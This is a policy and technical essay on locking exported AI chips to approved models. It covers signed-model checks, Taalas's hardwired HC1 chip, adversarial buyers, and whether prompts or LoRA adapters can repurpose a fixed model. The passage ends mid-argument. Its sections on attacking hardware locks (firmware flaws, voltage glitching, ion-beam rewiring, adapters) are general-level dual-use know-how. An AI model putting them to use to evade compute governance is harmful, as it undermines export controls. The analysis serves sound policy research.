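# Locking exported AI chips to approved models: how it could be done and whether it can be enforced

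## What does it mean to lock an exported AI chip to one model?

A model lock is any mechanism that limits an AI chip to models its seller has chosen. The buyer could, for example, run a model for public services on the chip but not one built for military work. AI chips are processors designed for the arithmetic behind systems such as chatbots, and governments treat the most powerful ones as strategic goods. A government that distrusts a foreign buyer usually either allows the sale or blocks it, and a model lock would give it an option between the two.

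Johan Falk's 2026 essay *AI baked into silicon* imagines a country that buys one million chips, each carrying a large language model (a system that reads and writes text) adapted to the country's society, culture and language. The country can run necessary infrastructure on the chips without depending on outside suppliers, but it cannot use them for other models, such as one built for military purposes. Falk expects that the chips will age quickly and no longer be of interest for commercial research, but will stay useful for administration in public services and assistance in health care.

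Falk only sketches the proposal, and he does not discuss how a seller would learn of a breach or how it could respond. He is an analyst with a background in physics, science journalism and teaching, and he added the proposal two days after finishing an essay about Taalas, a Canadian start-up that builds a model into a chip's circuits. (The chipmaker AMD has since moved to buy Taalas, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026).) The independence Falk describes is also partial, because a country that owns a million working chips can keep running them without anyone's permission but must return to the seller, or to a competitor, for replacements and newer models.

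Others had argued earlier for finer controls on chips. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that far-reaching export restrictions hurt American firms, risk alienating partner countries and are hard to enforce. It argues that mechanisms on the chip could allow narrower rules, aimed at the end use (what the buyer does with an exported item) and the end user (who does it). O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues are more guarded in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). They write that regulators who could see what chips were doing might have less need to keep them out of a country, but might have to be extremely confident before relaxing any existing control.

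### Models, chips and signatures

A model consists mainly of numbers called weights, often billions of them. Each weight sets the strength of a connection between two artificial neurons. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's output fits a large body of examples. CSET's *AI Chips*, an older explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that training one leading system took up to a month of computing and $100 million, and O'Gara and colleagues write that frontier developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more. The base weights are the weights at the end of training, before any later adaptation.

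Inference is the use of the finished model. The chip takes an input, multiplies and adds it with the weights, and produces a token, which is a word or a piece of one. Then it repeats the work for the next token. The central step in each layer of the model is

y = Wx

where x is a list of numbers standing for the input, W is a table of weights, and y is the result that goes on to the next layer. Models differ in the size and arrangement of their layers and in some intermediate steps. But a civilian model and a military one use the same kind of arithmetic, and what mostly separates them is the numbers in W.

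This is the main reason it is hard to lock a chip to one model. A programmable chip, such as a GPU (graphics processing unit, the usual processor for AI), loads W from memory. Whoever controls the memory can replace W and run any compatible model. The multiplication itself doesn't show whether the output will be a tax letter or a military order.

Chips are easier to restrict than models because they are physical objects that few factories can make, while anyone can copy a model once its weights are public. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms for controlling AI hardware, gives the standard argument that computing power is detectable, suppliers can exclude people from it, and regulators can measure it. A US rule of November 2026 removed the export control on the weights of advanced models while tightening the controls on chips (Holland & Knight,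 *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

A rule about permitted models would probably sit in a programmable chip's firmware. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes firmware as the code closest to the hardware, which a manufacturer can update without redesigning the chip. Firmware can control, among other things, what software the chip will start, so an attacker would also look there early.

A digital signature lets the firmware recognise an approved file. The seller holds a secret number, the private key, and uses it to compute a short code from the file. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the code matches that file and that the holder of the private key made it. If someone alters a single weight, the check fails. O'Gara and colleagues describe this arrangement for signed permissions, in which the issuer keeps the private key and the chip stores the public key in memory that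 nobody can modify. The public key doesn't need to be secret, but it must be protected from replacement, because a buyer who could substitute a different one could sign any model.

Cremean (2026) defines US export controls as federal regulations that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. For advanced chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, decides on export licence applications.

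### Circuits, keys and promises

A seller can build a restriction into the chip's circuits. In a hardwired chip, the manufacturer makes the base weights of one model part of the physical circuitry, as Taalas did with a small language model from Meta, and the chip cannot replace them with another set. This limit holds without anyone guarding a key or sending an inspector. However, Falk points out that the manufacturer cannot correct a flaw or a bias after delivery, keeps no record of use and cannot revoke access.

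Cryptographic keys can also restrict which models a programmable chip runs. In an approved-model check, the chip verifies that a model file carries a valid signature from the seller or a regulator, and won't run the file without one. CNAS notes that mechanisms on the iPhone's chip similarly prevent the installation of unauthorised applications. The hardware behind the check can still run anything, so the restriction depends entirely on the check.

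A promise is a commitment by the buyer, in a contract or as a condition of an export licence, not to run certain models or serve certain users. Nothing in the chip enforces it. For example, Nvidia sells some GPUs for gaming and others for AI training in data centres. O'Gara and colleagues mention that customers have bought the gaming GPUs in large numbers and connected them for training, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service.

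The word "licence" has two meanings in this field. An export licence is a government's legal permission for a sale. An operating licence is a signed, expiring digital permission without which a chip stops or slows down. A seller could link the two. CNAS suggested that early firmware versions of an operating licence could follow the terms of the chips' export licence.

Some restrictions are fully in place when the chip is delivered, while others depend on continuing control, meaning the power to change, renew or withdraw a chip's permissions after delivery.

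| Where the restriction sits | Fixed at delivery | Continuing control |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | The base weights of one model, set at manufacture | None, short of replacing the chip |
| Keys | A permanent list of approved models | New approvals by signature, or an operating licence that expires |
| Promises | A contract term with no later reporting or review | A legal duty to seek permission before changing the use |

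Some US chip controls now continue to apply after export. Under the November 2026 rule, a foreign data centre that already holds advanced chips covered by US controls may need BIS authorisation if it begins to provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A change of customer can therefore trigger the requirement even if no chip moves. However, the rule concerns who receives the computing power, whereas a model lock concerns what the chip runs.

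The buyer in Falk's example wants chips that will keep working if relations with the seller break down, but an operating licence lets the seller stop them. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because it creates geopolitical leverage that many states will find unacceptable. A hardwired chip avoids this problem, but it becomes outdated because its model is fixed at the factory. Falk reckons that developers release new frontier models about every six months. The seller also cannot withdraw a hardwired model if the buyer turns hostile.

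### The buyer as adversary

How strong a lock is depends on who is trying to break it. Here that is the buyer, a state or large company that lawfully possesses the chips, can open them in a laboratory and has years to work on them. CNAS uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get round a mechanism, including an ordinary company evading regulations, so the word doesn't imply hostility. A friendly buyer's government may also change while the chips are still in service.

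O'Gara and colleagues observe that chip security work has mostly protected users from outsiders who wanted their secrets or control of their machines. A lock may instead have to withstand attacks by the chip's buyer, who controls the building, the network and the electricity supply. Even switching a chip off can create an opening for tampering.

How hard a buyer will try depends partly on how much it fears discovery. O'Gara and colleagues use a scale of three settings:

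- Minimally adversarial: attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery.
- Covertly adversarial: attackers will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid being caught.
- Openly adversarial: attackers will spend very large sums and do not care who finds out.

A country that hopes to buy next year's chips from the same seller probably belongs in the covert setting, but it belongs in the open setting if an embargo or war leaves it with no further deliveries to lose. A seller therefore cannot determine the setting once, at the time of sale, by judging the customer's character.

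Ansari sorts attackers by their means instead. Commercial firms would mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and in the logic that validates a licence. Well-resourced groups outside government could add selective physical attacks, such as disturbing a chip's voltage during a check. States with specialised laboratories could cut and rewire the circuits with a focused ion beam, or read signals through microscopic probes. Ansari adds that this last kind of attack does not scale, because editing or probing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for a very capable state.

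For an order of a million chips, the number of chips an attack can unlock matters more than whether an attack is possible at all. If an attack takes weeks of laboratory time per chip, the buyer can unlock only a handful, but a mistake in the checking code or a stolen signing key could let the buyer unlock the whole order.

Existing products do not meet this standard. CNAS judged in January 2024 that commercial security features were not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a design with a higher aim, resisting tampering even by states. Ansari argues for a more modest target, at least against states, of ensuring that an attack leaves evidence an inspector can find later, which helps only if the buyer allows inspections.

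### Three tests of enforceability

Three questions determine whether a restriction can be enforced against such a buyer, and a lock can do well on one and badly on another.

Exported chips are locked to one model if the buyer cannot run another model on them. In practice, running another model means using a different set of base weights at a useful speed on a useful share of the delivered chips. Altering one chip in a laboratory does not defeat the lock unless the same method works on the rest.

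A buyer may be able to put a permitted model to a forbidden use. Falk's example excludes models "built for military purposes", which describes what their makers intended, but a seller worried about military power cares about how the models are used. A model that writes good letters in the national language for a health ministry can also write them for a defence ministry, and a restriction on weights doesn't distinguish between the two. Falk raises a similar case, in which someone buys a few thousand cheap devices with built-in models and uses them for disinformation. He thinks the smallest models are unlikely to give meaningful help in making a dangerous pathogen, so whether a permitted model is enough depends on the use and on how capable the model is. He also notes that Taalas's chip has memory for adjusting the model, and that an actor with resources might use it to remove safeguards.

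Enforcing a lock depends partly on whether anyone can detect a breach and act on it. If the lock is only a written promise, this is the only defence. Ansari finds that US chip controls depend on someone being able to verify end use and end user after the sale, and to notice when chips pass through a third country to a forbidden buyer. The controls themselves provide no way to do either. Hardwired chips make breaches harder to detect and stop, because they can work without any connection to the seller and the seller can't disable them. An operating licence lets the seller disable a chip, but the seller has to know when to do so, and a buyer who has already defeated the licence check can keep using the chip anyway.

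## How does a chip with a model built into its circuits work?

The main working example of a hardwired chip is the HC1, which Taalas announced in February 2026. It runs Llama 3.1 8B, an eight-billion-weight model that Meta released in mid-2024 and that anyone can download. Taalas designed the chip for speed and low cost, and locking it to a model was a side effect.

### Inside the HC1

On a GPU, the weights usually sit in memory chips beside the processor, which has to fetch them again for every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. With eight billion weights at 16 bits each, a GPU serving a single user moves 16 gigabytes of data per token. Moving this data takes up much of the time and energy. Taalas avoids this by storing the weights on the same piece of silicon that does the arithmetic.

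The chip stores the model's weights in mask ROM, memory whose contents are set by a pattern that the factory prints on the chip. *Ankhdjet* (Pai, 2026), a paper about an open-source tool for designing such chips, describes the memory cell in Taalas's patent filing. Each cell is a single transistor, and a tiny vertical connection called a via can join it to a read-out wire. The placement of the vias determines the stored values, which stay the same for the life of the chip, with or without power.

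Accounts differ on where the multiplication happens. Ljubisa Bajic, the company's chief executive, says in The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* that one transistor both stores a four-bit weight and multiplies by it, but he won't explain how. Pai thinks that an amplifier first turns the stored value into an ordinary digital bit and that separate logic then does the multiplying, but he notes that the patent filing doesn't describe anything past the amplifier's output. The public documents therefore don't show which account is right. This makes little difference to the lock, because in both accounts every weight in the ROM comes from the printed pattern.

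The HC1 works through the model layer by layer, as a GPU does, except that the weights in each multiplication are fixed. Between the multiplications, other circuits relate the new token to the earlier ones in the conversation, using intermediate results from those earlier tokens. The chip keeps these results, called the KV cache, in SRAM, a fast rewritable memory.

The SRAM has to be rewritable because it stores data that differs for each conversation. It also holds adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. The chip adds their output to that of the fixed base weights, so a buyer can alter the model's behaviour without changing the base weights.

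The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the HC1 in a 6-nanometre process. The chip has 53 billion transistors and measures 815 square millimetres, close to the largest area that chipmaking machines can print in one piece. According to The Next Platform, a card with one chip draws about 200 watts and a server with ten cards draws 2,500 watts. At that rate, the million chips in Falk's example would need 100,000 servers drawing 250 megawatts.

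To fit the model on one chip, Taalas had to store the weights at low precision. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports a proprietary 3-bit format combined with some 6-bit parameters. A 3-bit number can take only eight values, so the model on the chip is a less precise version of the one Meta published, and Taalas acknowledges some loss of quality. A regulator who had tested and approved the published model would need to test the chip's version as well.

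### How fast is it?

Taalas claims the HC1 produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user. heise online tried the company's public chatbot and reached almost 16,000. It also gathered figures for other hardware running the same model.

| Hardware running Llama 3.1 8B | Tokens per second | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | about 17,000 | Taalas |
| Taalas HC1, through the public chatbot | almost 16,000 | heise online |
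| Cerebras | about 1,936 | Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm |
| Nvidia H200 GPU | about 230 | Nvidia |

The chatbot test supports the claim about speed, but heise online ran it on a service that Taalas operates, so it provides no data on power consumption or cost. When HC1 launched, nobody outside the company had published measurements of the chip itself. The comparison also favours the HC1 somewhat, because less precise weights mean less work per token, but rounding in the measurements can't explain an eightfold lead over Cerebras.

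Speed matters for a country in Falk's position because it determines how many people one chip can serve. It may also make a buyer more willing to accept a fixed model.

### Why can't software replace the model?

Mask ROM has no circuit for writing, so no driver, firmware update or stolen signing key can change what it contains.

A buyer might try to put another model in the HC1's rewritable memory (SRAM), but the chip has too few transistors to hold a second model of the same size there. A standard SRAM cell uses six transistors for each bit, so another eight billion 3-bit weights would need 144 billion transistors, almost three times as many as the whole chip has. Feeding the weights in from outside a piece at a time would bring back the traffic that the design is meant to avoid. A much smaller model might fit in the SRAM, but only if the surrounding circuits could run it from there, and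 Taalas has not published enough of the design to tell.

Those surrounding circuits are also specific to the model. Pai writes that in both his design and Taalas's, the units that relate tokens to one another contain no weights but have dimensions chosen for one model. A model with layers of a different size would probably not run on the chip even if someone found a way to supply its weights.

However, the lock covers only the card. The HC1 plugs into an ordinary server, whose own processors can run any software. heise online points out that a compressed Llama 3.1 8B runs, very slowly, even on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap hobby computer. A buyer can therefore run other small models on the machines around the chips, but not at the HC1's speed.

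### What does a new model require?

A factory builds a chip in layers. For each layer, a machine uses light to project a pattern from a plate, called a photomask, onto a silicon wafer, and chemical processing turns the pattern into parts of transistors or into wires. The transistors come first and the metal wiring goes on top.

Taalas says that only two of the HC1's layers, both metal, change from one model to the next. The chip has more than 100 layers, according to SiliconANGLE. Taalas can reuse the rest of the design and its masks, but a new model still needs two new masks and new chips from the foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs.

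Taalas says this takes about two months, though reports differ on what that includes. The Next Platform writes that a customer can go from a finished set of weights to working cards in that time. SiliconANGLE applies the figure to tape-out, when a designer hands the finished design to the foundry, so manufacturing would take more time. AI Central's newsletter article *Hardwired* cautions that Taalas hasn't yet shown that it can keep to two months at production volumes. A Taalas executive told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as having chips made for it in reasonable volumes.

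Whoever controls the masks and the foundry therefore controls the model. This is convenient for a seller because there is only one decision to make, before anything leaves the country. A government could examine a model before the foundry makes the masks and forbid the order if it objected. A buyer that wanted its own model, such as one trained on its national language, would have to hand over the weights, so the seller would know exactly what the chips contained.

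A buyer could escape this control by making its own hardwired chips, but it would need a chip design, a mask supplier and a foundry with a suitable process. A state with all three already depends less on the seller, and could use the same foundry to make programmable chips.

### The cost of the masks

Hardwiring a larger model is expensive because each chip holds a different part of the model and needs its own set of masks. Ordinary AI systems use many copies of one chip, which can all be made with the same set.

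*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of building GPT-oss 120B, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion weights, into circuits. With one small multiplying circuit for each weight, the model would cover 176,000 square millimetres of silicon in a 5-nanometre process. A single chip can't be much larger than the HC1, so the model would need more than 200 different chips. Each would need its own set of masks, at roughly $30 million a set, so the masks alone would cost over $6 billion.

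Their remedy, which they call Metal-Embedding, moves the weights out of the transistors and into the wires above them. It relies on the small number of values that a coarse weight can take. A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, so among the 2,880 weights that feed one artificial neuron in this model, many are the same. The circuit can add up all the inputs that share a weight first, and multiply afterwards:

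Σ wᵢxᵢ = Σᵥ v · (sum of all xᵢ whose weight is v)

Suppose the inputs 2, 5 and 1 have the weights 3, 3 and −1. The circuit adds 2 and 5, multiplies the sum by 3 to get 21, and then adds 1 × −1 to get 20. A whole neuron takes 16 multiplications instead of 2,880. Each neuron has one region of circuitry for each weight value, and the model consists of the wires that lead each input to the region for its weight.

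The regions themselves are the same on every chip, so in this design the chips can share 60 of their 70 mask layers. GPT-oss 120B fits on 16 chips, and Liu and colleagues estimate that sharing cuts the cost of their masks from $480 million to $65 million. They put the total one-off cost of a first version at $184 million and the cost of updating the weights later at about $44 million.

They also estimated the one-off cost for other models, from $38 million for an 8-billion-weight Llama to $462 million for Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. A large order would make these costs easy to afford, since $38 million spread over a million chips is $38 a chip. A government that wanted a dedicated model for a single ministry would find the cost harder to justify.

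Nobody has made this chip. Liu and colleagues laid out the circuits with commercial design software and simulated the complete system, which produced about 250,000 tokens a second in the simulation. That total is spread across up to 216 simultaneous conversations, or roughly 1,160 each, so it isn't comparable with Taalas's figure for one user.

All the layers that need the most advanced lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, are in the shared part of the design. The layers that carry the weights need only an older, cheaper kind. Liu and colleagues suggest making wafers in advance with everything except the weights and finishing them when a model is ready. The paper doesn't discuss what this means for export, but a buyer that obtained the unfinished wafers and the design could probably add its own model at a foundry that couldn't have made the rest of the chip. A seller relying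 on hardwiring would therefore have to guard its unfinished wafers as carefully as its masks.

Researchers outside the countries that now restrict chip exports are also working on the technique. Most of the paper's authors work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and one is at the Chinese chip designer Cambricon.

### A public tool for turning weights into masks

Ankhdjet, the compiler that Pai published in 2026, translates a model file into instructions for a mask. It handles only models whose weights are all −1, 0 or +1. With these weights, the circuit doesn't need to multiply, because it only adds, subtracts or skips each input. In the chip, each weight is one transistor that connects to a positive wire, a negative wire or neither.

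The compiler writes each block of the model as a plain text grid of plus signs, minus signs and zeros, with one character for each transistor. The rest of the layout stays the same. Pai ran two different sets of weights through the whole design process, including the final checks before manufacture, and only the mask differed. This is the clearest public demonstration that a model can exist on a chip purely as a mask pattern.

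Pai has submitted test chips for manufacture in a decades-old 130-nanometre process and expects to receive them in 2027. They hold only a small grid of weights and can't run a language model. But because the compiler is open to anyone, the step from weights to mask pattern is no longer a trade secret, and a seller's control depends more on the foundry.

The compiler could also help a seller or regulator check an order. It computes a digest (a short code that changes if the data change) for every block of the mask pattern. An inspector could run the approved model through the compiler and compare the digests with those of the files sent to the foundry. Pai included the digests to catch accidental changes, but the same comparison would show whether someone had substituted another model.

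Such a check would have to start from exactly the right file. When Pai rounded the high-precision weights of a Microsoft model to −1, 0 and +1, about 32 million of them (1.5 per cent) differed from the rounded version that Microsoft had released. He calls the result a near twin of the model. The compiler rejects high-precision files unless the user asks for this conversion.

### What would changeable weights cost?

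*Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (Kamal and Pedram, 2026) gives a rare estimate of how much extra circuitry a chip needs to keep its weights changeable. It describes a small image generator designed for superconducting circuits, which work at very low temperatures and use components called Josephson junctions where ordinary chips use transistors. With hardwired weights, one version of the generator needs 2.8 million junctions. Rewritable weights would let the same chip run any model of the same shape, but the additional circuits for comparing and routing signals would multiply the logic by 6.8 to 11. Including memory, the total would be 31 to 75 million junctions.

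These ratios don't carry over to ordinary silicon, because memory is exceptionally resource-intensive in superconducting circuits. Liu and colleagues found a much smaller difference in silicon. Their hardwired circuit takes up 95 per cent of the area of the SRAM that would hold the same weights, although the SRAM would also need multiplying circuits.

Both results suggest that changeable weights require substantial extra hardware. A hardwired chip is therefore unlikely to contain unused circuits that a buyer could switch on to load other models, though a programmable chip restricted only by firmware might. If a maker did include such circuits in a hardwired chip, they would take up enough area for an inspector with the layout to find them.

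A "hardwired" chip can still leave some of the model's numbers changeable. In Liu and colleagues' design, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers sits in rewritable memory. Ankhdjet likewise leaves the last step of some models, which turns the result back into tokens, outside the ROM. A seller who wants a lock would need to know which parts of the model the buyer can still overwrite.

### Models that need many chips

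The HC1 is almost as large as a chip can be, but it holds only eight billion weights, far fewer than leading models have. Liu and colleagues' design holds about 7.5 billion a chip. Taalas expects its second generation, the HC2, to hold up to 20 billion. At 20 billion a chip, a model with one trillion weights would need 50 chips and one with two trillion would need 100, though an executive told The Next Platform that models with trillions of weights would need only a few tens.

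Taalas plans to run larger models by splitting their layers across several cards. Each card runs its layers and passes the result to the next over the server's standard internal connection. AI Central considers this a much harder engineering problem than building the HC1, and points out that Taalas has not yet shown that a model of 70 or 200 billion weights runs as efficiently across several chips.

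If a model is split across several chips, the chips in a set are not interchangeable, so a buyer whose chip fails needs a replacement with the same part of the model. That gives the seller some influence after delivery, which a single-chip model doesn't, though a cautious buyer would order spares. Splitting the model could also weaken the lock, because intermediate results pass through a server that the buyer controls. The buyer's software could probably alter them in transit, giving the buyer another way to change the model's behaviour besides adapters.

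Public reports describe the HC2 only as a planned chip. In February 2026 Taalas expected to have a 20-billion-weight model on a chip by the summer and a leading model running across several cards by the end of the year. heise online reported that the company planned to deploy the HC2 in the winter. It also reported that the chip would use a standard 4-bit format, which should reduce the loss of quality. In August SiliconANGLE described the HC1 as a test chip and gave only a target model size for the HC2. For now, the model that a seller could demonstrably lock into a chip is a small one from 2024.

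### AMD's purchase of Taalas

AMD, which competes with Nvidia in AI chips, announced on 6 August 2026 that it had agreed to buy Taalas, and completed the purchase on 17 November. It did not state the price in either announcement. *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, values the deal at about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, citing AMD's quarterly report. Up to $1.4 billion of that depends on certain conditions. NDTV Profit's *AMD Jumps 4% From Day’s Lows Even As Peers Sink* gives the same total. AMD has set no date for a first product, according to *AMD-Aktie* (2026), a German stock-market report.

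Neither company appears to have offered hardwiring as an export restriction. AMD (2026) gives faster and more efficient inference as the reason for the purchase and does not mention export limits. Taalas also talked about speed and cost when it presented the HC1. The idea of using such chips to limit what a foreign buyer can run comes from Falk's essay, which was written outside the industry.

AMD's plans may even weaken the restriction. The company intends to sell Taalas's technology in systems that also contain its Instinct GPUs, which could run any compatible model. For the restriction to work, a seller would have to export the hardwired chips without the GPUs.

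## Can the permitted model be turned to a forbidden use?

A hardwired chip fixes a model's base weights but not what the model is used for. Llama 3.1 8B, the model in Taalas's HC1, is a general language model that can translate, summarise, answer questions and draft text on almost any subject. Armies, like public services, have a great deal of administrative work. An army that schedules fuel deliveries to bases needs much the same help as a health service that schedules vaccine deliveries to clinics. A transport ministry could use the chip to summarise maintenance reports on buses, and an air force could summarise reports on fighter jets by sending different text to the same unaltered chip.

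The seller's main protection is that the model isn't very capable. When planning something complicated, an eight-billion-weight model from 2024 will make mistakes that a leading 2026 model would avoid. But it makes the same mistakes in civilian work, and a seller who hardwires a better model for the hospitals also gives the army a better model.

### Llama in military hands

Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama forbids using the model for military purposes, warfare or espionage. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for US defence and national security agencies and their contractors, and it later extended the exception to allied governments. One use Meta announced was an Oracle project to condense aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster. An airline might want to use the model for the same task. The policy therefore separates permitted from forbidden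 use by who the user is, and the weights are the same in both cases.

A few days before Meta announced the exception, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (Reuters, 2024) described a tool called ChatBIT. Six researchers from three Chinese institutions had further trained an early 13-billion-weight version of Llama for questions and dialogue on military subjects. Two of the institutions were under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. The researchers intended the tool to help with intelligence and operational decisions. Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its policy.

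ChatBIT is good evidence that military researchers want to adapt open civilian models and that a written ban does not stop them, but weak evidence that the military benefits. The researchers reported that it outperformed some other models but didn't explain how they measured performance, and Reuters found no confirmation that the army had put it into service. They used only about 100,000 military dialogue records, which is small by the field's standards. In October 2025 Reuters reported, from procurement notices, patents and research papers, that Chinese military bodies and their suppliers were increasingly using models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its weights. An army with access to models like these would want a locked foreign chip mainly for its speed and low running cost.

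The buyer of a hardwired chip can't change the base weights the way ChatBIT's developers changed Llama's, but can still change the model's inputs and, on a chip like the HC1, add adapters.

### Instructions, documents and surrounding software

A prompt is the text that a language model receives before it answers. It can contain instructions ("translate the following into French"), examples of the work wanted, and documents. Documents matter most for a fixed model because they supply facts that the weights lack. A model that was not trained on any manual for a particular tank can still answer many questions about the tank if the relevant pages are in the prompt.

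Software on the server can find those pages by searching an archive, then copy the best matches into the prompt and send it to the chip. It can also pass the model's output to another program, such as a route planner or a database, and split a large job into thousands of small requests. At the claimed 17,000 tokens a second, one HC1 could produce about 1.5 billion tokens a day (author's arithmetic), enough to process a very large archive. All of this software runs on ordinary processors that the lock doesn't cover.

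Prompts have limits, however. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) compares three ways of steering a model without changing its weights. The first is an ordinary text prompt. A soft prompt replaces the text with lists of numbers that may not correspond to any word, and a prefix inserts such lists at every layer of the model. Each method can do everything the previous one can, and more. An early Llama model produced 24,426 different continuations when given each of its 32,000 tokens in turn as a one-token prompt, and at least 46,812 when Petrov and colleagues varied a single soft token instead.

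Their main result concerns attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. For every token, the model divides its attention among the others in shares that add up to one. A prefix takes some share p for itself, and the rest shrink in proportion:

new share of token j = (1 − p) × old share of token j

If a model gives three words shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, a prefix that takes half leaves them with 30, 15 and 5. The first word still gets twice the attention of the second. For a prefix of one position, the output of the attention step changes in an equally restricted way:

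new output = (1 − p) × old output + p × v

Here v is a fixed list of numbers that depends on the prefix and not on the user's text. The prefix can push the layer's output towards v, but unlike a change to the weights, it can't alter how much attention the layer gives each part of the text relative to the others.

Petrov and colleagues tested this with a tiny model that they had trained to sort digits into ascending order, which it did with 91 per cent accuracy. Retraining all its weights to sort in descending order gave 85 per cent accuracy, but using a prefix instead of retraining gave zero. They then trained another small model on four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two. This model couldn't identify which task to do on its own, but a prefix could select any of the four with at least 90 per cent accuracy. In a deeper model trained on the same tasks,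 a prefix could combine two of them, sorting the digits and then adding one, with 93 per cent accuracy. But when the new task was to count how often each digit occurred, accuracy was 1 per cent. They conclude that prompts and prefixes can bring out or combine skills a model already has but can't teach it a task that needs new patterns of attention.

Later papers complicate this conclusion. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefixes do change attention patterns significantly in real language models, and looks for another explanation for their poor performance. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), by the same three researchers as the sorting study, proves that a prefix on a single attention unit can approximate any continuous function. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) shows that a suitable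 soft prompt can make even an untrained one-layer network approximate a broad class of functions.

These proofs show that a suitable prefix or soft prompt exists, sometimes a very long one or one made of very large numbers, but not that a buyer could find one that gives Llama a useful new skill. Petrov and colleagues had already constructed a model that a single soft token could control completely. They explained that the model read its answers from a table stored in that token. A buyer would need all the answers to make such a table, and so would not need the model.

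For ordinary text prompts, the theory is less favourable to the buyer. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that text prompts of practical length can't make a model with fixed weights solve every task. Finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases. They also find that prompts much shorter than the task rarely help, and that with very long prompts the model tends to give the same answer to every question. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) describe in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* other limits of prompting that only a change of weights can overcome.

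A buyer probably couldn't use prompts alone to make the model do something it never learned, such as interpreting raw radar signals. But Llama can already translate, summarise and draft, so this limit does little to prevent the clerical and analytical uses an army would try first.

The hardware determines which of the three methods a buyer can use. Every chip of this kind has to accept text. Soft prompts require access to the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, which is in rewritable memory in the design by Liu and colleagues. A prefix consists of chosen entries in the KV cache, the chip's rewritable record of the conversation. The Next Platform reports that Taalas keeps the precise workings of the HC1 secret, so it isn't clear whether software on the server could write to the cache directly.

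### How large is an adapter?

Adapters give a buyer more control than prompts because they change how each layer responds to its input. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves a table of weights W alone and adds the product of two much thinner tables, B and A:

y = (W + BA)x = Wx + B(Ax)

The right-hand side shows why this suits a hardwired chip. The fixed circuits compute Wx as before. Separately, A reduces the input x to a short list of r numbers, B expands that list to the size of the output, and the chip adds the two results. The number r is called the rank. A higher rank lets the adapter make more independent changes to the layer. (In practice a fixed scaling factor multiplies BA.)

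As Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, set out, adapting one table takes

r × (number of inputs + number of outputs)

extra numbers. A table in Llama 3.1 8B with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs holds 16.8 million weights, and a rank-16 adapter for it needs 16 × 8,192, or about 131,000.

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with seven such tables. Four belong to the attention step. Two of these have 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, and two have 4,096 inputs and 1,024 outputs. The other three each connect a list of 4,096 numbers with a list of 14,336. The inputs and outputs of all seven add up to 81,920, so each unit of rank requires 32 × 81,920 numbers, or about 2.6 million.

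The last column of the table shows how many tokens' worth of KV cache would take up the same room as the adapter if both used numbers of the same precision. The model keeps 65,536 numbers in the cache for every token of conversation. The author calculated all the figures from the model's published dimensions.

| Rank | Extra numbers | Share of the model's size | Memory at 16 bits each | Equivalent tokens of conversation |
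|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 million | 0.03% | 5 MB | 40 |
| 16 | 42 million | 0.5% | 84 MB | 640 |
| 256 | 671 million | 8% | 1.3 GB | about 10,000 |
| 2,048 | 5.4 billion | 67% | 10.7 GB | about 82,000 |

Taalas hasn't published how much rewritable memory the HC1 has, but the chip's 53 billion transistors set a limit. At six transistors per bit, a rank-16 adapter stored at 16 bits per number would use about 4 billion, or 8 per cent of the total. A rank-2,048 adapter wouldn't fit, because even at 3 bits per number it would need 97 billion transistors, almost twice what the chip has.

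A chip that can hold a conversation of a few thousand tokens already has more rewritable memory than a rank-16 adapter needs. The designer could still stop the buyer from using that memory for adapters by leaving out the circuits that compute B(Ax).

### Could an adapter turn one model into another?

The lock would be useless if an adapter could make Llama behave exactly like any other model. Zeng and Lee (2023) prove in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* that adapters can turn one transformer (the type of network behind most language models) into any other of the same size if their rank is at least half the embedding size. The embedding size is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. It is 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, so the threshold would be 2,048, the bottom row of the table.

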